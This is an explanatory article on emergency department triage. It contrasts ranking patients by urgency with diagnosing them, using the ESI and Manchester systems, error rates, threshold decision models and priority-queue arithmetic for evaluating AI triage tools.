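# Emergency department triage: ranking patients by urgency versus diagnosing them, and how to evaluate AI tools

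## What does emergency department triage decide, and how does that differ from a diagnosis?

Triage is a short assessment, usually by a nurse, that sets how soon a clinician sees a patient who arrives at a hospital emergency department. The nurse gives each patient a priority level, which many papers call an "acuity level". Most systems have five levels, from immediate to non-urgent. Diagnosis, by contrast, identifies the condition that explains the patient's illness. It normally comes later, from a doctor who has examined the patient and seen some test results.

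Emergency departments triage because they often have more patients than their clinicians can see at once. American departments received more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). *Emergency Triage* (Mackway-Jones, Marsden and Windle, 2006) describes triage as clinical risk management for times when need exceeds capacity. When patients have to wait, someone has to choose the order. Seeing them in order of arrival is dangerous because a man with a twisted knee who came at noon would go in ahead of a woman who came five minutes later, struggling to breathe.

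"Triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort. In *Emergency department triage*, Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier (2011) adopt three conditions for it from earlier work by Iserson and Moskop. Resources must be at least modestly scarce, a health worker must briefly examine each patient to assess their needs, and that worker must follow an established plan or set of criteria. Emergency departments were late to adopt such plans. In the mid-1990s, a group of doctors and nurses in Manchester reviewed British practice and found that departments used different numbers of urgency levels, different names for them and different target waits, and that nurses decided largely by intuition.

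### From the triage desk to a diagnosis

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man walks in with pain in the centre of his chest. The triage nurse sees him first and has his account of the pain, his appearance, a few facts about his past health and vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen level. Aacharya and colleagues put this encounter at two to four minutes. Mackway-Jones and colleagues report a shorter average of 30 to 60 seconds from audits in Portugal, and attribute slower triage to the other jobs nurses take on at the desk.

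Triage assigns him a single level. Under the American rules described below, that is level 2, because his pain could come from an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle, as in a heart attack) but he doesn't need lifesaving treatment immediately. The nurse assigns this level without concluding that he is having a heart attack, and need not even think it likely, because emergency care gives extra weight to dangerous possibilities.

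The man next has an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The Emergency Nurses Association suggests one within 10 minutes for worrying chest pain and treats an abnormal tracing as grounds for level 2. The tracing can confirm or raise the man's triage priority, and it also gives the doctor some early evidence about the cause.

The doctor then examines him and questions him at greater length and more broadly than the nurse did. From this the doctor draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. For this man it might include a heart attack, a clot in the lungs, a tear in the wall of the aorta (the body's main artery), pneumonia, acid reflux and a strained muscle. The doctor orders blood tests and imaging to shorten the list, and may repeat some of them because one early result is not always conclusive. Finally, the doctor names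 a diagnosis, or sometimes only rules out the most dangerous conditions, and decides the disposition, which is whether the patient goes home, to a ward, to intensive care or to another service.

All this takes far longer than triage. In *The German Version of the Manchester Triage System and Its Quality Criteria*, Gräff, Goldschmidt and colleagues (2014) found that the median emergency department stay was 109 minutes among 45,469 patients at the university hospital in Bonn. Patients at the second-highest urgency level, where this man would probably be placed, stayed longest. The median covers all complaints and includes waiting time, so it is only a rough guide to how long a diagnosis takes.

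### The Emergency Severity Index

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is the usual triage scale in the United States. The Emergency Nurses Association, which owns it, cites a survey in which 94% of the country's emergency departments used it. Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, developed the idea for the scale in 1998. The nurse works through four decision points, A to D, in order, and can stop after one or two for the sickest patients.

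At point A, the nurse decides whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention immediately. A patient who is unresponsive, has no pulse or is in severe respiratory distress needs one, so the nurse assigns level 1. Lifesaving interventions include assisted ventilation, defibrillation and an injection of adrenaline, but not tests. For example, a patient with signs of a stroke may need a brain scan very soon, but that need alone does not justify level 1.

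At point B, the nurse assigns level 2 to patients whose situation could easily get worse, who are newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or who are in severe pain or distress. The handbook's examples have little in common medically: signs of a stroke, fever in a patient on chemotherapy, active suicidal intent, a possible ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb, which can rupture and bleed), and a health worker with a needle-stick injury. The health worker may feel well, but preventive treatment has to start soon to work.

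When a patient rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or higher, the nurse must consider level 2 but uses judgement in assigning it. A patient with an injured limb and pain of 10 out of 10 can wait with ice, elevation and painkillers, provided that the limb's nerves and blood vessels are intact. A patient with severe pain from a kidney stone or a sickle cell crisis belongs in level 2.

Patients who remain after points A and B are presumed stable. At point C, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the department will use before a doctor can decide whether to admit, transfer or discharge them. Patients expected to need none go to level 5, those expected to need one go to level 4, and those expected to need two or more go to level 3. A blood count and a urine test count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. CT scans, intravenous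 fluids, injected medicines and specialist consultations also count as resources, but physical examinations, tablets, prescriptions, tetanus shots and splints do not.

In the handbook's examples, a healthy three-year-old with earache needs an examination and a prescription, and goes to level 5. A 29-year-old with painful urination needs urine tests, which puts her at level 4. A 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen will need blood tests, fluids, a CT scan and perhaps a surgeon's opinion, and goes to level 3.

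This step gives levels 3 to 5 a mixed meaning, since they rank stable patients by the work they are likely to require. The ranking is useful because patients who need little can go to a separate, faster area, and the Emergency Nurses Association describes the count as a way to get the right patient to the right part of the department. But expected work differs from urgency, which is the harm that each further period of waiting is likely to do. A stable patient expected to need two routine tests ranks above a stable patient expected to need one, whether or not waiting is worse for the first.

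The resource count also depends on local habit. The association holds that a patient should need the same general resources in any department, but in its own table a 19-year-old with a sore throat moves from level 4 to level 5 if the department does not routinely take throat cultures. The count also involves some diagnostic thinking, because the nurse has to guess roughly what a doctor will suspect to predict the tests.

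Point D checks patients who look stable. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse reconsiders the level and may raise it. This also takes judgement, and in the studies the handbook cites, nurses assigned the right level only 59% of the time. Two of the handbook's examples are women with generalised abdominal pain. A 34-year-old with a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal readings stays at level 3. A 28-year-old whose last period was eight weeks ago, with a heart rate of 120 and blood pressure of 92/50, moves up to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy.

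### The Manchester Triage System

The Manchester group built its system around the presenting complaint, the main sign or symptom that the patient or a companion reports. The nurse picks the matching chart from about 50, which include chest pain, headache, limb problems and "worried parent". Each chart lists signs and symptoms, which the group calls discriminators, in descending order of priority. The nurse starts at the top, and the first discriminator the patient meets sets the urgency level, so in effect every patient is an immediate case until the nurse rules that out.

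Six general discriminators recur across the charts: threat to life, pain, bleeding, level of consciousness, temperature and how recently the problem began. Others are specific to particular complaints, as pleuritic pain (sharp pain on breathing) is to chest pain. A complete record can be as short as "chest pain, pleuritic pain, urgent". The group also tried to make the charts consistent, so that a patient who feels unwell with a stiff neck and a headache would be given the same urgency level whether the nurse used the chart for unwell adults, neck pain or headache.

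The nurse makes no assumption about the diagnosis, but the charts draw on knowledge of particular diseases. On the back pain chart, for example, abdominal pain raises a patient's priority because the two pains together may indicate an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the aorta. The nurse only has to ask about abdominal pain and does not need to consider whether the patient has an aneurysm.

Each Manchester level has a maximum wait for first contact with the treating clinician. The Australasian and Canadian scales, which Aacharya and colleagues compare with Manchester, also have maximum waits. Gräff and colleagues give the maximum waits for the German version of Manchester.

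| Priority level | Manchester, UK (minutes) | Manchester, Germany (minutes) | Australasian scale (minutes) | Canadian scale (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 240 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Triage scales that set maximum waits have nearly the same limits for the sickest patients but differ more for less urgent ones. Mackway-Jones and colleagues explain that local authorities set these times, and that politics influences them as much as medicine does, particularly at the less urgent levels. The ESI has no maximum waits.

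The two systems can also rank the same person differently, even when nurses apply the rules of each correctly. A patient with a simple wrist fracture and unbearable pain goes to level 2 on the Manchester charts, with a target of 10 minutes, because the charts put severe pain at that level whatever its cause. The Manchester group designed them this way to change what it regarded as poor treatment of pain. An American nurse following the ESI could give the same patient ice and a painkiller and assign a less urgent level.

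### Why a priority level is not a provisional diagnosis

The Manchester group considered designing its method to produce a diagnosis and decided against it. Mackway-Jones and colleagues give three reasons. First, an accurate priority is what helps staff manage both the patient and the department. Second, the encounter is so short that attempts at accurate diagnosis are "doomed to fail". Third, diagnosis does not correspond closely to priority. The second reason depends on what a nurse can do in a minute or two, so a much faster diagnostician would weaken it. The third would hold even if diagnosis were instant and always right.

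Patients with different diagnoses can have the same triage priority. A man with a heart attack and a woman with an ectopic pregnancy need different tests, treatment and specialists, but if both are stable on arrival, they are both level 2 on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI).

Patients with the same diagnosis can also differ in urgency. The manual gives the example of a sprained ankle. On the Manchester charts, a patient whose sprain causes unbearable pain should see a clinician within 10 minutes, one with moderate pain within an hour, and one with mild recent pain within two hours. The group once hoped to find "sentinel diagnoses", conditions that an auditor could look up afterwards to check whether the triage had been accurate. It gave up after concluding that even a diagnosis made in retrospect could not accurately predict the priority a patient should have had on arrival. The manual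 gives no figures for this, but the ankle example illustrates the problem.

A serious diagnosis isn't always urgent. In Bonn, five patients whom nurses had placed at the lowest urgency level later died in hospital, four of liver coma and one of a malignant disease. The first death came 11 days after triage, so an extra hour in the waiting room probably made little difference.

Triage also differs from diagnosis in that a priority level takes effect only by comparison with other patients, whereas a man is having a heart attack no matter who else is in the building. On a quiet morning he goes straight in. On a busy evening, with two patients at level 1 and four more at level 2 who came before him, he waits, even though his heart and his level are the same. Mackway-Jones and colleagues therefore distinguish the absolute priority that a nurse reads off the chart from a patient's relative priority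 within and between levels. Patients at the same level are usually seen in order of arrival.

The nurse is supposed to base the level on the patient's own risk, however crowded the department is. The Emergency Nurses Association complains that nurses have tended to assign levels according to how many beds were available, and calls it dangerous for colleagues to press for a lower level because the department is full. The department then uses everyone's levels to order the queue. The association points out that the levels are ordinal, meaning that the gap between 1 and 2 need not equal the gap between 4 and 5, so an average level makes no sense.

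### Four outputs that share one name

People use "triage" for at least four different outputs, and a person or program that is good at producing one may be poor at another.

A place in the queue is the output discussed so far. It settles when a patient is next to see a clinician.

A disposition settles where the patient goes afterwards. It is only loosely related to priority, but researchers sometimes use it as a stand-in because there is no gold standard for urgency. Gräff and colleagues did so at a Bonn hospital, which admitted every patient at level 1, 73% at level 2, 31% at level 3, 13% at level 4 and 9% at level 5. More than a quarter of the very urgent patients at level 2 therefore needed no hospital bed. Although this hospital admitted all its level 1 patients, even patients at that level may go home. Someone with a severe allergic reaction or very low blood sugar can arrive close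 to death but recover quickly once treated. Under the ESI handbook, nurses should ignore the likelihood of discharge when they assign the level.

A differential diagnosis is a list of possible explanations for one patient's symptoms. A program that returns such a list ranks diseases but doesn't decide which patient should be seen first. Someone still has to set each patient's priority by considering how ill the patient is now and how quickly each possible condition does harm.

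The fourth output is advice to someone at home on where to seek care. The Manchester group's telephone version reduces the five levels to three, which amount to care now, care within hours and care that can be delayed. The adviser cannot see the caller, who may not be the patient, and has no waiting patients to rank. The adviser does need to know about local services, such as how the dental service handles emergencies and which pharmacy is open all night. Pain also affects priority differently. Severe pain always means care now, but the adviser disregards milder pain because it is so hard to assess over the telephone.

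Disasters and pandemics may require different triage rules, because the aim can shift from meeting each patient's needs to saving as many people as possible.

### Counting the errors

Undertriage means giving a patient a lower priority than the reference standard, which is the priority a study treats as correct. Overtriage means giving a higher one. Undertriaged patients wait too long, while overtriage mostly delays care for other patients.

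Sensitivity and specificity also apply when a study divides patients into just two groups, urgent and not urgent. The reference standard determines which patients are truly urgent. Sensitivity is the share of those patients whom triage marks as urgent, and specificity is the share of the remaining patients whom triage marks as not urgent.

Van Veen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2008), in *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care*, provide figures for an example. They compared the Manchester levels of 13,554 children at two Dutch hospitals with a reference standard that drew on vital signs, diagnosis, tests, treatment and follow-up, and they counted levels 1 and 2 as high urgency. Scaled to 1,000 children and rounded, their results look like this:

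| | Truly high urgency | Truly low urgency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage level 1 or 2 | 33 | 199 | 232 |
| Triage level 3, 4 or 5 | 19 | 749 | 768 |
| Total | 52 | 948 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 33 out of 52, or 63%, and specificity is 749 out of 948, or 79%. The 19 children in the first column whom triage placed too low were undertriaged, and the 199 in the second column whom it placed too high were overtriaged. Only about one in seven of the children at the top two levels belonged there, largely because urgent cases were rare. When 948 children in 1,000 can safely wait longer, placing 21% of them too high is enough to outnumber the urgent children at those levels.

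The same study gives several rates of undertriage. Across all five levels, 12% of the children were assigned too low a level and 54% too high a one, usually by a single level. Counting only high-urgency children who were triaged as low-urgency, the rate is 19 in 1,000 children, or about 2%. Those same children are 37% of all the children who were truly urgent. Each rate is correct for its denominator, but rates from two studies are comparable only if both use the same denominator, such as all patients or only urgent ones.

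## Why does emergency care look first for rare conditions that kill?

Emergency staff give extra weight to rare, deadly conditions because missing one usually does far more harm than a false alarm. In the Dutch study of children, nurses put about six children in the top two urgency levels needlessly for every one who belonged there. Moving them all up the queue still did more good than harm if the benefit of helping one urgent child was more than about six times the harm of moving up one child who didn't need it.

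### The threshold for acting

The same reasoning works for a single patient. Let p be the probability that the patient has a dangerous condition that earlier care would help. If the patient has it, moving them up the queue gains B. If not, moving them up costs C, mostly in longer waits for other people. The expected gain is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, so the nurse should move the patient up when

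p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

If B equals C, the threshold is 50%, and the nurse should go by whichever possibility is more likely. If B is ten times C, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If B is 50 times C, it is 1 in 51, or about 2%. A nurse who moves up patients exactly at that last threshold will be wrong 50 times for every time they are right, and the benefit of the one success will just offset the 50 errors. The ratio of 50 is only an illustration.

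The rule goes back to the threshold model of medical decisions, which Pauker and Kassirer set out in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980) for treatment rather than queues. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restate the simplest case, in which the doctor has no further test to order, in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, and H is how much worse off it leaves a patient who doesn't. This is the formula above with H in place of C.

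B includes only the harm that care can prevent. Suppose a disease kills 20% of untreated patients, treatment prevents half of those deaths, and treatment kills 0.2% of everyone who receives it. B is then 10%, and the threshold is 0.2% divided by 10%, or 2%. If treatment prevented none of the deaths, no probability of disease would justify it, however deadly the disease.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk twice. If p is the probability that a patient has a clot in the lungs, B should be the average benefit of prompt care to people with such clots, but if p is the probability that the patient will die of one, B has to be the benefit of preventing a death.

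Djulbegovic and colleagues let a patient's own view of the harms raise or lower the threshold for treatment, because the same patient bears both the benefits and the harms. In a queue, seeing one patient sooner makes others wait longer, so someone other than the patient has to decide how much extra waiting is justified. In practice, whoever designs the triage scale makes that decision.

The model prescribes what a consistent decision-maker would do, but clinicians have made little use of it. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, one reason is that the calculated thresholds look implausibly different from the ones doctors seem to act on.

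### Two lists for the same chest pain

A doctor who could consider only five causes of chest pain would pick different ones depending on the aim. The table below gives invented figures for 10,000 patients, each of whom has exactly one of ten conditions. A death counts as preventable if it happens when the doctor leaves the condition off the list but not when the doctor includes it.

| Cause of chest pain (illustrative figures) | Patients | Preventable deaths per 1,000 patients with the condition | Preventable deaths among the 10,000 |
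|---|---|---|---|
| Strained muscle | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Acid reflux | 2,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Panic attack | 1,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Pneumonia | 700 | 30 | 21 |
| Pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) | 400 | 5 | 2 |
| Clot in the lungs | 200 | 150 | 30 |
| Collapsed lung | 150 | 40 | 6 |
| Torn aorta | 40 | 500 | 20 |
| Ruptured oesophagus | 10 | 400 | 4 |

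The five most likely causes are muscle strain, reflux, panic attack, acute coronary syndrome and pneumonia. One of these is the true cause for 9,200 patients (92%), but conditions not on the list account for 62 preventable deaths.

The last column is probability multiplied by preventable harm. Its five largest entries are acute coronary syndrome, a clot in the lungs, pneumonia, a torn aorta and a collapsed lung. This danger list contains the true cause for 2,090 patients, or 21%, but misses only 6 preventable deaths.

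Different figures would change the size of the gap between the lists, but not which list does better on each measure. The five most likely causes include the true one at least as often as any other five, and looking for the five with the largest entries in the last column prevents at least as many deaths as looking for any other five. If the four rarest conditions caused half as many preventable deaths, the likelihood list would miss 32 preventable deaths and the danger list would miss 4.

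A disease's place on the danger list also depends on how common it is. A ruptured oesophagus is far more lethal than pneumonia, but it comes sixth because it is so rare here.

Working doctors aren't limited to five diagnoses, so they can keep muscle strain in mind along with everything else. The limit matters when researchers impose one. Kristen Panthagani makes this point in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026) as part of an objection to a study of AI diagnosis.

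### Raising priority and ruling out disease

Nurses and doctors both put dangerous conditions first, but in different ways. The triage nurse raises a patient's priority on suspicion, without ruling out any disease. The doctor then works through the cannot-miss diagnoses, which are conditions dangerous enough to consider even when they are unlikely, and rules them out by questioning the patient, examining them and running tests.

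In its handbook for the Emergency Severity Index, the Emergency Nurses Association teaches nurses to assign level 2 to a patient with a sudden, severe headache, because the patient may be bleeding around the brain. If a patient arrives confused and nobody knows their history, the nurse assumes the confusion is new and assigns level 2, although it could be long-standing dementia. The nurse also assigns level 2 to a woman who has just given birth if her systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) is above 150, even if she has no other symptoms, because she may have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder. About 60% of women who first develop it some time after the birth had not been diagnosed with high blood pressure during the pregnancy.

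The nurse doesn't need to know which dangerous condition to suspect if an earlier start helps with all of them, because the decision then depends on their combined probability. In the table, a clot in the lungs, a collapsed lung, a torn aorta and a ruptured oesophagus together account for 4% of patients, though three of the four are each below a 2% threshold.

The doctor has to distinguish a clot in the lungs from a torn aorta because their treatments conflict. Blood-thinning drugs treat the clot but can kill a patient who is bleeding from a torn aorta.

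Medical students learn that doctors should think "worst first". In *Undifferentiated and Differentiated Patients* (2008), the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine (SAEM) tells them to put the most serious conditions at the top of the differential diagnosis and to consider less serious ones after ruling those out. For chest pain, it names seven serious conditions, the same seven that the table lists as causes of preventable death. It also warns students not to settle on one explanation too early. For example, an elderly diabetic patient with nausea and vomiting may have a stomach problem but could also be having a heart attack.

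Doctors also consider how likely each condition is. Loyola University Chicago's *Emergency Medicine Clerkship* asks students to rank possible diagnoses by both threat to life and probability. SAEM adds that doctors can often exclude several dangerous causes with a good history and physical exam, and that not everyone with chest pain needs blood tests, a scan and an electrocardiogram.

The 1980 version of the threshold model explains why a doctor would test for a condition that is too unlikely to treat without a test result. Pauker and Kassirer derive two thresholds for the probability of disease instead of one. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and acts on the result when the probability is between them.

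An example with invented figures shows how far apart the thresholds for testing and for treating without a test can be. Suppose treatment helps a sick patient by 20 units and harms a well one by 1. With no test available, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Now add a test that detects 95% of sick patients, gives a false alarm in 10% of well ones, and harms every patient by 0.05 units through risk and delay. To get the best expected result, the doctor should now test when the probability is between about 0.8% and about 45%, treat without testing above that range, and do neither below it.

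A patient with a 2% probability of disease should therefore have the test, even though the doctor would be right not to treat if no test were available. Of 1,000 such patients, 20 have the disease and 19 of them test positive. Among the 980 who don't have it, 98 test positive and 882 test negative. A negative result leaves a risk of 1 in 883, or about 0.1%. That is below the lower threshold, so the doctor can rule out the disease and stop looking, even though the risk is not zero.

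### What false alarms cost

In that example, 98 patients get unnecessary treatment so that 19 others can get the treatment they need. In practice the doctor might order a second, more precise test first, which would spare many of the 98 the treatment but expose them to more testing. The calculation already allows for the harm to these patients, and testing is still worthwhile at a probability of 2%, but it stops being worthwhile if the doctor also tests everyone whose probability is 0.5%.

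False alarms at the triage desk make other patients wait longer. In trauma care, they also occupy whole teams. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, a German study, describes this as a particular burden outside normal working hours, when fewer staff are available.

C also varies. Moving a patient up does almost no harm in a quiet department, but much more in one where several other patients may also be in danger. If B stays at 50 while C rises from 1 to 5, the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. A threshold that changes with crowding is hard to reconcile with the Emergency Nurses Association's instruction to ignore crowding when assigning a level, unless a senior nurse accounts for the queue afterwards. But that nurse learns little from the levels if most patients are at level 2.

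Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to ignore warnings or respond to them more slowly. B would then shrink, because moving a patient up achieves little if staff don't act quickly. The formula misses this effect because it treats B and C as fixed, so anyone who sets a very low threshold has to consider it separately.

### The error rates that trauma systems accept

Trauma systems set numerical targets for this trade-off. In the United States, ambulance crews decide whether to take an injured patient to a specialised trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the targets as at most 5% of seriously injured patients taken to ordinary hospitals (undertriage) and at most 35% of patients with minor or moderate injuries taken to trauma centres (overtriage).

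The targets are stricter for undertriage because it leads to deaths. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults had 20% lower in-hospital mortality at top-level trauma centres than at other hospitals, and 25% lower mortality after a year.

Trauma systems fall short on undertriage, the more serious error. A systematic review that Newgard and colleagues cite found undertriage of 14% to 34% and overtriage of 12% to 31%, so the systems it covered met the overtriage target but missed the undertriage target. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* gives a looser Dutch undertriage limit of 10% and reports that no trauma system in the world that includes all hospitals meets either undertriage limit while keeping overtriage acceptable.

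There is less agreement on how much overtriage is acceptable. *Characteristics and demography of low energy fall injuries* gives a range of 25% to 50%, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives a maximum of 50%.

Sources also disagree about what the 5% is a percentage of. Newgard and colleagues calculate it as a share of seriously injured patients. According to *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients*, a study of one Stockholm hospital, the American College of Surgeons calculates it as a share of all patients who did not trigger the highest level of trauma team response, usually a much larger group.

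The undertriage rate can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Sulej-Niemiec, Kopta and colleagues (2026), in *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department*, reviewed 4,922 injured patients aged 65 or over at a hospital in Kraków, Poland, where staff used an adapted Emergency Severity Index. Staff placed 33 of the 96 severely injured patients at levels 3 to 5. Those 33 were 34% of the severely injured, about seven times the 5% target, but 0.7% of the 4,821 patients at levels 3 to 5, which would easily meet the target. The target was set for trauma systems, not for ordinary triage desks.

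One of the American guideline's rules implies a much higher threshold than 2%. In the 2011 revision, experts added a new criterion, such as a type of wound, only if at least 20% of the patients who met it were seriously injured. By the formula above, a 20% threshold is right when the benefit is four times the cost, while a 2% threshold requires a benefit about 50 times the cost.

They changed the rule for the 2021 edition because that percentage depends on how common serious injury is and so varies from study to study. A criterion can now qualify with a likelihood ratio of at least 2, meaning that the sign is at least twice as common among seriously injured patients as among others. This makes studies easier to compare, but the ratio alone isn't enough to decide whether a crew should act, because a ratio of 2 raises a 2% probability of serious injury to about 4% and a 20% probability to about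 33%.

### Who is undertriaged

Undertriage is most common among older people. Half of seriously injured older adults in the United States receive care outside trauma centres, according to Newgard and colleagues. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, a study of 12 German trauma centres, found that patients who were undertriaged by one definition of need had a median age of 70, compared with 55 for those who got a trauma team.

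Staff in Kraków may have placed some severely injured patients too low because those patients were alert. Sulej-Niemiec and colleagues compared patients with head or neck injuries on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for deep unconsciousness to 15 for fully alert. The median was 5 among severely injured patients whom staff had placed correctly and 15 among those they had placed too low, so most of the undertriaged patients were awake and talking normally. The comparison covered only 71 patients, and the researchers decided to make it after seeing where the injuries were.

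Other warning signs can also fail in older patients. Internal bleeding usually speeds up a younger person's heartbeat, but age or medication can prevent this in an older one. The nurse may then greatly underestimate the probability of bleeding, even if the threshold for acting on it is sensible. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch some of these patients but cause many more false alarms. The alternative is to change the signs that staff look for. The 2021 American guideline does this for adults aged 65 and over by treating a systolic blood pressure below 110 as a high-risk sign, and it also directs crews' attention to some low-level falls.

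It is harder to establish how much harm undertriage does to these patients. In Kraków, 5 of the 33 undertriaged patients died in hospital, compared with 29 of the 63 whom staff had placed correctly. The correctly placed patients had worse injuries on average, so this difference doesn't mean that a low priority protected anyone. The German study of vehicle accidents cites a comparison with the opposite result, in which 30% of undertriaged patients and 21% of correctly triaged patients died, but none of the undertriaged patients in the German study itself died.

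The benefit of trauma centres is also less certain for older adults than for younger ones. Newgard and colleagues report that some studies found lower mortality and others found no effect. According to them, the prevailing view is still that seriously injured older adults should go to trauma centres until the evidence is clearer.

Age is one of several risk factors for undertriage. The highest estimate that Newgard and colleagues cite is that field triage misses 51% of seriously injured children. The Emergency Nurses Association cites a study of triage in American veterans' hospitals in which Black patients received less urgent levels than white patients, with a larger gap for Black men than for Black women. It also cites research that found up to 31% undertriage among patients with abdominal pain, and 52% among those over 80. Experience doesn't reliably help, since in another study it cites,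 more experienced nurses tended to undertriage and less experienced ones to overtriage.

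## Can a better diagnosis produce a worse queue?

A better diagnosis can produce a worse queue, as an invented example shows. Twenty patients are waiting for one doctor, who spends 15 minutes with each. Two are in danger and the other 18 can safely wait. Tool A names each patient's most likely condition, which is harmless in all 20 cases. It misses the two patients in danger but is right about the other 18, so it is 90% accurate about who is in danger. Tool B flags six patients as possibly in danger, including the two who are. It is wrong about the other four, so it is 80% accurate.

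Tool A gives the doctor no reason to change the order, so the doctor sees patients in order of arrival. The first waits 0 minutes, the last waits 285, and the average is 142.5. The two in danger could be anywhere in the line, so their expected wait is also 142.5 minutes. With Tool B, the doctor sees the six flagged patients first. They wait 37.5 minutes on average, and the other 14 wait 187.5.

To compare the two queues, we count each minute of waiting as 50 units of harm for a patient in danger and 1 unit for anyone else. The table adds three more tools.

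| Tool | Accuracy | Average wait of the two in danger (minutes) | Waiting cost of the two in danger | Waiting cost of the other 18 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flags nobody | 90% | 142.5 | 14,250 | 2,565 | 16,815 |
| B: flags six, including both in danger | 80% | 37.5 | 3,750 | 2,775 | 6,525 |
| C: flags four, including both in danger | 90% | 22.5 | 2,250 | 2,805 | 5,055 |
| D: flags two, one of them in danger | 90% | 82.5 | 8,250 | 2,685 | 10,935 |
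| Perfect: flags only the two in danger | 100% | 7.5 | 750 | 2,835 | 3,585 |

Tools A, C and D are equally accurate, but the total weighted waiting time in A's queue is more than three times that in C's. Accuracy counts a missed patient and a false alarm as one error each. In this queue, a missed patient in danger waits for hours, and each minute has a weight of 50. A false alarm makes the patients behind wait 15 minutes longer, but most of those minutes have a weight of 1.

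Tool B is better than Tool A at any ratio above 1, and the choice of 50 affects only the size of the gap. The 20 waits add up to 2,850 minutes in any order, so a tool can only change how that time is divided among the patients, and Tool B gives less of it to those in danger.

Even when patients keep arriving, reordering them can't shorten the average wait if every group takes equally long to treat on average. This follows from Kleinrock's conservation theorem, which Virtamo's *Priority queues* proves for a single server who finishes each job before starting the next.

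### When patients keep arriving

Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, worked out the average waits in a queue with priorities. Cobham's example was messages waiting for a crowded communication channel, but the formulas also apply to patients who arrive at random and wait for one doctor, who takes flagged patients first and never interrupts a treatment.

Technion's *Priority Queues* (2014) gives the short derivation in full. The load, ρ, is the share of time the doctor is busy. It is the sum of ρ₁, the share spent on flagged patients, and ρ₂, the share spent on the rest. R is the average time a new arrival waits for the doctor to finish with the current patient, counting zero if the doctor is free.

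A flagged patient waits for R and then for the flagged patients already in line. The average number in line equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait, W₁, so treating them takes ρ₁W₁. This gives

W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, which rearranges to W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁).

An unflagged patient waits for R, for everyone already in line, and for the flagged patients who arrive later and go in first. Those later arrivals add ρ₁W₂, so

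W₂ = R + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂, which rearranges to W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)).

Suppose treatment averages 15 minutes and varies according to an exponential distribution, in which many treatments are short and a few are very long. R is then 15 minutes multiplied by the load. The formulas give these average waits:

| Load | Share of patients flagged | Flagged patients (minutes) | Other patients (minutes) | All patients (minutes) |
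|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | – | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 30% | 9 | 18 | 15 |
| 50% | 60% | 11 | 21 | 15 |
| 90% | None | – | 135 | 135 |
| 90% | 30% | 18 | 185 | 135 |
| 90% | 60% | 29 | 293 | 135 |

A flag saves a patient only a few minutes at 50% load but can save nearly two hours at 90%. The penalty for being missed also grows with load. Dividing the second formula by the first shows that an unflagged patient waits 1 / (1 − ρ) times as long as a flagged one, which is twice as long at 50% load and ten times as long at 90%.

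These waits are only illustrations, because an emergency department has several doctors and busier and quieter hours. Virtamo notes that the analysis is hard to extend to several servers (here, doctors) unless treatment times follow the same exponential distribution for all patients.

### How many patients to flag

Now suppose 10% of arriving patients are in danger and the load is 90%. A selective tool flags 30% of all patients and catches nine in ten of those in danger. A cautious tool flags 60% and catches everyone in danger. Patients in danger wait an average of 29 minutes with the cautious tool and 35 minutes with the selective one, because those the selective tool misses wait about three hours.

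The selective tool is 78% accurate and the cautious one is 50% accurate. A tool that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate but would leave patients in danger waiting 135 minutes. Ranking the three tools by accuracy therefore puts them in exactly the wrong order. The average wait across all patients is the same with each tool, so the tool that gives patients in danger the shortest wait also causes the least total harm from waiting.

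At 50% load the selective tool is slightly better, with an average wait of 9.7 minutes for patients in danger against 10.7, so the best share to flag depends on how busy the department is. *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs* (Beja and Sid, 1975) gives a general result for queues with two priority classes. The best rule can always put everyone of at least average importance in the upper class, and at high enough load it puts practically everyone there.

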